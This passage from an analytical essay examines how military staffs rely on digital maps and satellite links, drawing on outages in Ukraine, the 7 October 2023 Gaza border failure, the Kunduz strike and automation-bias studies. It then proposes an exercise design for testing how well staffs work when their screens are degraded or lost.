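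Russia's defence ministry denied that the cut-off had made its drone units less effective. The bloggers who contradicted it support the war and had little reason to invent a Russian failure, so their accounts deserve more weight. They show that coordination became slower and clumsier, but not how much ground Russia lost as a result.

### Fake repairs and stolen passwords

A unit that has lost its link wants it back quickly, and an enemy can exploit this. After the February cut-off, Ukrainian hackers set up automated Telegram accounts that offered to register Russian terminals. According to The Insider, the hackers collected the locations of nearly 2,500 terminals and almost $6,000 in fees. Ukraine's defence ministry confirmed the operation.

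Delta's users had faced a similar trick in mid-December 2022. The Record's *Military operations software in Ukraine was hit by Russian hackers* describes messages that warned users to update their digital certificates. The attached files imitated an installation while copying documents, emails and browsing data. Checking the sender's address would not have exposed the trick, because the messages came from a defence ministry employee's hacked email account.

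The ministry said it stopped the attack "in the preparation stage", and The Record corrected an early version of its story that said Delta had been breached. Delta stayed online, so no unit had to work without it.

Hackers got a little further that August. One of Delta's developers said that a fake login page had captured one user's details. The journalist Yury Butusov reported instead that malware on two servicemen's computers had given Russians their passwords. The intruders saw one part of the map, with Russian positions in the south, until Delta's security blocked them after 13 minutes. The ministry said it had recorded no intrusion at all. A pro-Russian group later claimed a much larger breach, but Recorded Future's *Joker DPR and the Information War* describes the claim as probably exaggerated. If Butusov is right, the loss was small because each user is allowed to see only part of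 the map.

These were attempts to steal information, and none of the accounts mentions anyone changing what Delta showed. But users can add objects to Delta by hand, so an intruder with a soldier's password might be able to do so too, as well as view the map. If one in every 100,000 of the 8 million objects added each month were planted, the map would gain 80 false icons a month. Staff who noticed a few of them would probably take them for ordinary mistakes.

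### A fault that looked like bad weather

On the night of 14 October 2026, a Ukrainian drone team on a reconnaissance flight had trouble with its Starshield terminal, the military version of Starlink. A soldier from the unit described the failure in Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Starlink* (2026), a Greek article based on Ukrainian reporting. The team first blamed the weather because ordinary Starlink was working, but a storm would probably have disturbed both. In the morning they found that other Starshield terminals had failed too, and they warned other units not to launch. Some units had already lost drones worth millions of dollars in total.

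SpaceX had set a speed limit of about 160 kilometres an hour on Starlink terminals without telling Ukraine's forces, and terminals that moved faster lost their signal. The limit applied unevenly. UA.News' *The Ukrainian Ministry of Defense is trying to determine reason* reported disconnections at speeds from 72 to 161 kilometres an hour, and NV's *Ukrainian drones lose Starlink signal at speeds as low as 110 km/h* (2026) reported that a corps was cancelling missions near Huliaipole. A crew that tested its terminal on the ground before take-off could have found nothing wrong, so a useful test had to include fast flight.

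Units on the ground also noticed a change. In *Starlink disruptions felt on the front lines of Ukraine*, a Reuters report from the Donetsk region, an artilleryman said his connection to headquarters had deteriorated significantly. Officials cited in the report said the White House had ordered the restriction while President Trump was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. The defence ministry set up backup channels while it tried to find out what had happened.

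The restrictions ended after about a week, according to the Greek account. On 12 November President Volodymyr Zelensky said that the speed limit had been back for several days along the whole front. Meduza's *Zelensky says Starshield again being restricted at the front* (2026) reported that interceptor drones could no longer fly fast enough to catch Russian jet-powered drones, some of which had hit their targets. Ukraine was again asking the United States what had caused the restriction.

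### What the dependence buys

The ministry's figures do not show how many targets Ukraine would have hit without Delta. Troops recorded 105,798 drone hits under one of its programmes in January 2026 and 200,218 in June. These totals count what units logged, and part of the rise may come from better recording, since drone units were giving up paper reports in early 2026. The programme also rewards the teams with the best results, which gives crews a reason to log every hit they can.

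The outages are better evidence of how useful the satellite link is. Each time either side lost it, live video and drone control suffered most, while commanders could usually still talk to their troops by other means. An army that had refused Starlink in 2022 to avoid depending on it would have fought every day without the link, as the Russians did in that week of February.

This dependence isn't overreliance by the first section's test, because a crew that flies by Starlink when it has nothing better is making sensible use of the evidence available to it. The criticism applies more to those who equip and train the units, since they have known since 2022 that somebody else can switch off the link. An American engineer serving with Ukraine's Azov unit said in Euromaidan Press' *Starlink crackdown cripples Russians* that units use Starlink even where fibre-optic cable or local wireless would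 do, which he called "incredibly simple and cheap". He runs a fibre-optics laboratory and may favour his own trade, but the Russians' return to cable suggests he is right about fixed positions. A cable between two bunkers doesn't help an interceptor drone in fast flight, and Ukraine had no ready replacement for Starlink in that task.

Ukraine was still trying to expand its use of Starlink in the summer of 2026, when Zelensky asked American officials to help him get Musk's permission to guide strikes inside Russia with it (Fortune, 2026). That would let Ukraine reach more targets, but it would also let SpaceX and the White House stop another Ukrainian operation.

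### The Gaza border, 7 October 2023

During the outages in Ukraine, soldiers were still at their posts and could use radios. On the Gaza border, however, Hamas used drones and snipers to disable cameras, communications masts and remote-controlled guns while its fighters broke through the fence and stormed the bases where soldiers watched the screens. At the Nahal Oz base, they killed 53 soldiers, including some from the surveillance unit.

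The Israeli army's main inquiries, published in February and March 2025, concluded that Hamas had defeated the army's Gaza Division for several hours and that higher headquarters were slow to grasp the scale of the attack. The army had expected raids at no more than eight points on the border, but Hamas had prepared more than 60 routes. When a headquarters hears of fighting in a few places and can't see the rest, it tends to assume that the attack is the one it planned for.

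Residents hiding in their homes were describing the attack by phone and text message. Their reports were an independent source of information, but the army had no good way to collect hundreds of calls from civilians and map them. At Nir Oz, a kibbutz where the attackers killed or kidnapped about a quarter of the residents, the first soldiers arrived after the last attackers had left.

The inquiries also criticised the army for relying on the border barrier and on early warning from intelligence, with too few troops behind them. The planners had used sensors in place of soldiers who could have fought and reported without them. This is a stronger case of overreliance than anything the watch did that morning, because the watch had no working screen to rely on.

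### Kunduz, 2015

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in the Afghan city of Kunduz and killed 42 people. The crew meant to hit a building a few hundred metres away that the Taliban had seized. US commanders summarised the military's investigation in November 2015 and released a redacted version the following April.

The gunship had taken off early, without a full briefing or the list of protected sites that included the hospital. Its data links failed in flight, so it could no longer send video or exchange electronic messages. The crew knew the links had failed and still had a voice radio.

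The misleading information came from the aircraft's own targeting system. The crew believed someone had fired a missile at them and moved to a more distant orbit, which made the system less accurate. When they entered the correct coordinates, the system pointed at an empty field. They looked for a nearby building that matched Afghan troops' spoken description and chose the hospital. The American controller on the ground couldn't see the hospital or the intended target, so he couldn't correct them.

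The crew reasonably doubted coordinates that led to a field. But when the gunship returned to its first orbit, the system pointed to the right building, and the crew still kept to the one they had chosen by eye. After seeing the system err once, they gave it too little weight when it was working again, which is closer to algorithm aversion than to overreliance.

The headquarters at Bagram could have caught the mistake over the voice radio. About a minute before firing, the gunship's crew read out the coordinates of their target. They were the hospital's, and the headquarters had the list of protected sites, but nobody checked the coordinates against it. The gunship opened fire at 2:08 a.m. MSF reached Bagram by phone at 2:20, but officers there didn't understand what was happening until 2:37, after the gunship had stopped firing.

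## Testing whether a staff can work without its screens

When Russian command posts lost their drone video in February 2026, their staffs went back to radios and field telephones. Accounts of that week describe the equipment they used, but not how accurately the staffs understood the battle afterwards. To measure that, somebody has to know where every unit really is and compare that with where the staff think it is. This is nearly impossible in war but fairly easy in an exercise.

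### Staffs that went without

The most useful study would train some staffs on digital tools and others on paper, then have both work without the digital tools and compare how well each group understood the battle. None of the studies discussed here did this, although an army may have done it without publishing the results. The evidence on real staffs comes from officers' accounts and exercise notes, which can show that a problem is plausible but not how large it is.

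The US Army's 4th Infantry Division tested the Force XXI equipment and in 1999 became the Army's "First Digital Division". Lindemann, in *When the Screens Go Dark*, quotes a 2002 Army Research Institute report on the division. One brigade commander had banned paper maps from his command posts to make his soldiers use the digital ones, and later credited the ban with much of the unit's success. The researchers found that the division didn't have enough people to run digital and paper methods side by side. They also found that skills in managing information fade faster than other skills, so units were likely to spend more of their training time on the digital systems.

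This suggests that a staff could lose the ability to plot by hand without anyone deciding it should, because the constant practice the software requires leaves no time for anything else. But the passages Lindemann quotes from the report don't measure how well the division worked with its screens off.

The institute's later advice to trainers has the same gap. *Digital Systems and Battle Staff Integration* (Meliza, Lockaby and colleagues, 2004) describes a guide for judging whether a staff's proficiency with its digital systems is low, medium or high. A staff could reach the highest level without showing that it could do anything unaided. Experienced digital units had told researchers that they spent less time finding out where friendly forces were. That is a gain, but a staff has to do this work itself when the digital map fails.

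A US Marine battalion offers a more encouraging example. *A New COC* (Marine Corps Gazette, 2020), by four of its officers, describes how the battalion fought a two-week exercise with map boards, pins, radios and text chat. It split its staff between two identical command posts of 19 people each, so that one could run the battle while the other moved or slept. Enemy rocket artillery destroyed a neighbouring battalion's command post, which had large tents, generators, projectors and dozens of computers.

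The officers don't report how accurate their map boards were. Their command post may have survived because it was small and looked like any other group of trucks, and a digital command post might be made just as hard to spot. They had also planned to work from paper, so they never had to switch from screens during a battle. Their experience shows that a modern staff can run a battalion from paper if it prepares to, but not how a staff that expects to have screens would cope without them.

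### Experiments on students, pilots and doctors

The closest model for a proper test is a Berlin laboratory experiment reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012). In it, 56 engineering students looked after a simulated spacecraft life-support system. All of them first found and fixed faults by hand for 40 minutes. Three groups then had a decision aid for two hours while a fourth continued by hand, and at the end everyone worked by hand again.

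The students who had used an aid still diagnosed faults as accurately as before, and they did it faster. The only decline was in the group whose aid had also carried out the repairs. Those students became slightly worse at keeping the oxygen level within limits, which the software had been doing for them, while the other two aided groups improved.

Near the end of the aided period, the aid gave one wrong diagnosis. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed that diagnosis, while only one of the 14 students without an aid got the same fault wrong. Two hours with an aid had done little harm to the students' ability to diagnose faults alone, but many didn't use that ability when the aid gave them an answer.

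In an earlier experiment by Endsley and Kiris (1995), people had more trouble taking over. Manzey and colleagues report that participants took longer to make decisions on a planning task after they lost an automated aid, and that those whose aid had needed only their consent slowed down most. A staff that approves plans drafted by software is in a similar position. If the software fails, the staff may still make a good decision, but too late for it to be useful.

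These experiments lasted hours, while a staff may use its tools for years. Manzey and colleagues warn that their results may understate the loss in real work. Their students had all first learned to work by hand, which many young staff officers may never have done.

Airline pilots are a better guide to how manual skills hold up over years of using automation. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. They had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, mostly in highly automated aircraft. With the automation off, they could still handle the controls and read the instruments fairly well, although only two said they practised flying without the autopilot and its guidance display at least sometimes. Their one clear weakness in hand flying was holding the right speed after breaking off a landing.

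The pilots had much more trouble keeping track of where they were. Without the navigation computer and its moving map, they had to follow radio beacons and a printed chart, a skill they had all learned but no longer practised. "You have to build that picture, rely on it, and update it," Casner told Inside Science. Seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, three descended below the permitted height, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot finished without a significant error.

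The researchers also introduced faults in the instruments and secretly switched off the warnings. When the altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 compared it with the other altimeters. Twelve strayed from their assigned height, including all five who hadn't made the comparison and seven who had. Noticing a fault, finding the correct information and acting on it were therefore separate steps, and some pilots who managed one step failed at the next.

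This transfers to a headquarters better than it may seem to. Plotting radio reports takes little skill with the pencil, but a staff officer also has to remember which units have reported, work out where the others must be by now, and notice when two reports can't both be true. The pilots had trouble with these kinds of skill. They also fade quickly. A 1971 study cited by Casner and colleagues found that pilots' reasoning skills had deteriorated significantly after four months without flying, while their hand skills had held up.

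But a staff can share the work among many people and often has minutes where a pilot has seconds. Casner and colleagues also had no comparison group of pilots who had always flown without automation, so some of the mistakes may simply show that the task is hard, especially at an airport most of the pilots had never used.

Medical studies have the advantage of being based on real work. Endoscopists look for growths in the bowel with a camera, and some now have AI that marks suspicious spots on the video. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Polish study of 19 endoscopists and 1,443 examinations done without AI. The doctors found a type of precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of these examinations before AI became routine, and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study had no group that never used AI, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the fall.

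A Norwegian trial found no such loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,013 examinations by 13 endoscopists before, during and after they used AI. The experienced doctors found growths of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before they had AI and 27.2 percent after they lost it. For the less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9 and 36.3 percent, but the difference almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination.

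The Norwegian result is precise enough to cast some doubt on the Polish one. In the Polish study, the odds of finding a growth fell by 27 percent, while the data from the experienced Norwegian endoscopists are hard to reconcile with a drop of more than 24 percent. However, the two studies counted different kinds of growth, and three of the seven less experienced Norwegian endoscopists did 25 or fewer examinations after losing the AI. Neither study is much evidence about a headquarters, because an endoscopist without AI still has the same live video, while a staff without its map has to build a new picture from reports.

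### How to run the test

An evaluator first needs a record of the true situation, which a computer-simulated battle provides automatically. Starting with a simulation is also safer than starting with a field exercise, where a false map could cause real vehicles to collide.

Each staff then fights four battles of similar size and difficulty, each with a different kind of feed:

| Feed | What the evaluator does | What a good staff does |
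|---|---|---|
| Correct | Leaves it alone | Uses it and raises few false alarms |
| Late | Holds back every report by 20 minutes | Sees that reports are old and asks units where they are now |
| False | Moves one friendly company two kilometres and deletes an enemy battery, with current timestamps | Finds the conflict with other reports and corrects the picture |
| Absent | Switches it off | Plots from radio and written reports |

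Lindemann thinks every commander should be able to cut the power to the command post and trust the unit to carry on. Cutting the power would be a useful drill, but it tests only how a staff handles the loss of its feed, which is the easiest failure to notice.

The evaluator should vary the order of the feeds, and the battle in which each is used, from staff to staff. Otherwise an easy battle could make one kind of failure look harmless. Order also matters because a staff that has just discovered a false icon will probably be more suspicious in its next battle. The evaluator can check for this by comparing the staffs' first battles separately.

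The evaluator stops play at moments the staff can't predict, covers the maps and questions each officer alone. Some questions should be about where things are, such as which side of the river B Company is on, and others about what comes next, such as which battalion will run short of fuel first. The officers also say how sure they are of each answer.

Records of what officers looked at can't replace these questions, because a person can look at a reading without taking it in. Of the 18 students in Berlin who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation immediately after the students made their decisions and asked them what they had seen. Five students had followed a wrong diagnosis after opening all the readings, and four of them could not correctly report what the readings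 showed.

The evaluator can score positions by how far each answer is from the truth, and other answers as right or wrong. To score confidence, let *p* be the probability an officer gives to an answer, and let *o* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Over *n* answers, the average penalty is

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2.$$

An officer who is right 60 percent of the time gets a penalty of 0.33 if they always claim to be 90 percent sure, but only 0.24 if they always claim to be 60 percent sure. The difference matters because a commander can allow for a staff officer who admits to guessing.

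For the late and false feeds, the evaluator should record separately when somebody first doubts the map, when somebody checks it against another source, and when the staff correct it. The altimeter test shows why recording only one of these times isn't enough. The battle with the correct feed is a control, because a staff that questions everything will appear to notice every fault quickly but will also waste hours on faults that don't exist.

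Suppose a digitally trained staff scores 50 out of 100 without its digital map. That could mean that its officers have forgotten how to work on paper, that they never learned, or that nobody could do better in such a battle. To tell these explanations apart, the evaluator needs three groups of staffs: one trained only on paper, one trained on paper and then moved to digital tools, and one trained only on digital tools.

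If the paper group also scores 50, the battle itself is hard. If the paper group scores 70 and both other groups score 50, the officers who once learned on paper have probably lost the skill, and regular refreshers might restore it. If only the group that never learned on paper scores 50, the army needs to change its basic course. The comparison is fair only if the groups have similar experience and the paper staffs' training was as thorough as the digital staffs'.

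Training with a tool does not necessarily leave people worse off without it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later independent work of six endoscopists and reported better results from those who had trained with AI. With only six people, one talented doctor could account for the difference, but a tool that keeps pointing out what a beginner has missed may well teach something.

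The test would be expensive because each data point requires a whole staff. If scores typically vary by about 15 points from one staff to another, the evaluator would need roughly ten staffs per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20-point gap between groups. Three groups would require 30 staffs. An army could start with small battalion staffs and a few hours of simulated battle, which would at least show how much scores vary.

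### Why the average score can mislead

Suppose the test gives these results. A staff with a working digital map scores 90, the same staff scores 50 when the map fails, and a staff that never had the map scores 70. If the map is down for a share *q* of the time, the digital staff's average is

$$90(1-q) + 50q = 90 - 40q.$$

This is higher than 70 as long as *q* is below one half, so the digital map does better on average unless it is down more than half the time. Hardly any army would keep a system that unreliable.

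The average gives every hour equal weight. In a 100-hour operation with five hours of failure, the digital staff averages 88. If the failures come at random, most will probably fall in quiet hours, but an enemy who can jam the network will wait for a critical moment, such as a river crossing.

The digital staff's weighted score is 90 − 40*w*, where *w* is the share of the operation's outcome that depends on the hours when the map is down. If those five hours decide more than half the outcome, the division can end up worse off than it would have been with paper, even though the map worked for the other 95.

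The gap is even more serious if the staff must reach a minimum score to avoid disaster. Suppose a crossing fails whenever the staff scores below 60. The paper staff always gets across, while the digital staff fails every time the enemy takes down its map. If the enemy takes down the map in three crossings out of ten, the digital staff averages 78 but fails those three crossings.

The paper staff's score of 70 assumes that its radios still work, and jamming may block those too. The digital staff's score of 50 may also be too high if the feed is false, since officers who don't know the map is wrong have no reason to start plotting by hand. An evaluator should therefore report a separate score for each kind of failure, and the worst result alongside the average.

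The example also shows that average scores can make preparation look wasteful. Suppose regular practice on paper raises the staff's score without the map from 50 to 65, but takes time from digital training and so lowers its score with the map from 90 to 88. If the map is down 5 percent of the time, the average falls from 88 to just under 87, and a commander judged on the average would cancel the practice. But at the crossing, without the map, a staff that had practised would score 65 and get its division across.

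### Remedies and their costs

Planted errors have the best experimental support. In the second Berlin experiment, 88 students used an aid that eventually gave a wrong diagnosis. Nine of the 44 who had never seen the aid fail followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had seen it fail once before.

The protection from meeting an earlier failure may not last. When a later failure came after five correct diagnoses, none of the 22 students who had met an earlier one fell for it, compared with six of the 22 who hadn't. When it came after 20 correct diagnoses, two students who had met an earlier failure fell for it, compared with three who hadn't. These numbers are too small to prove that the effect wears off, but they are no reason to expect one planted error at the start of a course to protect a staff for a year.

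People may also learn to catch only the kind of error they met in training. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, describes an experiment in which 24 people trained on an alarm and diagnosis system. Those who experienced missed alarms in training became better at catching them, but no better at rejecting a wrong diagnosis. A related experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), also with 24 people, found that experiencing rare failures made people check the aid's advice more thoroughly, though not always thoroughly enough. Trainers would therefore have to plant several kinds of error, including missing icons.

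The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is more pessimistic and concludes that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The Berlin results are consistent with this if "prevent" means "eliminate", since two students still made the mistake. Cutting errors from nine to two would still be well worthwhile in a headquarters.

Planted errors take up instructors' time and also reduce trust in the tool. In Berlin, the students' trust fell sharply after one failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. The students kept checking almost everything, as intended, but a busy staff might instead stop using a good tool. Trainers also have to remove every planted error before the unit takes the system to war.

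Showing uncertainty on the map takes less of the staff's time, but the evidence for it is weaker. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* (2025) tested a tactical map on which software identified targets. Users understood the situation better when a label beside each target always showed the probabilities than when they had to move the pointer over a dot to see them. The study had few users and tried only these two designs.

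Labels take up space on already crowded maps, and they are only as reliable as the data behind them. Showing a report's age should help when a feed is late, but it could make a planted report with a current timestamp more convincing.

Independent checks can catch a false report if the second source is separate and someone takes in what it shows. An officer could write down where he thinks a unit is, based on its radio reports, before looking at the digital map. He would then be less likely to see in the reports only what the map had led him to expect, though nobody seems to have tested this with staffs.

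The main drawback of checking icons by radio is the time it takes. If a staff calls 12 companies every hour and each call takes two minutes, the calls take up 24 minutes of radio time an hour, and each transmission may help the enemy locate the sender. Calling three companies chosen at random each hour takes six minutes. The first call to a moving company will probably reveal a delay that affects every icon. A single misplaced icon is harder to find, and the staff has a 25 percent chance of finding it in any hour and about a 68 percent chance within four hours.

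Of these remedies, only regular practice without the tool prepares a staff to work when the feed fails. The evidence for it comes mostly from pilots and is mixed. Casner and colleagues recommend more frequent practice of reasoning skills, but pilots who said they practised handling puzzling instruments did no better with the three faults than those who didn't. The researchers suspect that airlines rehearse the same few familiar failures. A staff that switches off its map at the same time every month may likewise learn to cope only with that planned outage.

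Nobody knows how often a staff needs to practise. American rules don't let pilots fly on instruments alone after six months without practice, and the 1971 study found serious losses of skill after four. An army could begin with a drill every three months, score it as described above, and lengthen or shorten the interval depending on how much scores drop between drills. Because staffs change members often, the army would also have to count how many people in each drill had done one before.

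Unaided practice takes the most people and time. An officer in the 4th Infantry Division said he didn't have enough soldiers to run the intelligence computer and also update the paper maps. With fewer people and less time, a staff could have one person keep a rough plot of only the most important units, using radio reports alone. The plot would give the staff a second source while the digital map works and a starting point when it fails. The person keeping it would also have to follow the battle closely, which may itself preserve the skill. Among the 747 pilots, those whose minds wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors without the computer. That is only a correlation, and careless pilots may both daydream more and navigate worse. The plot also remains a separate source only if the person keeping it doesn't copy positions from the screen, which will be tempting whenever the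 radio goes quiet.
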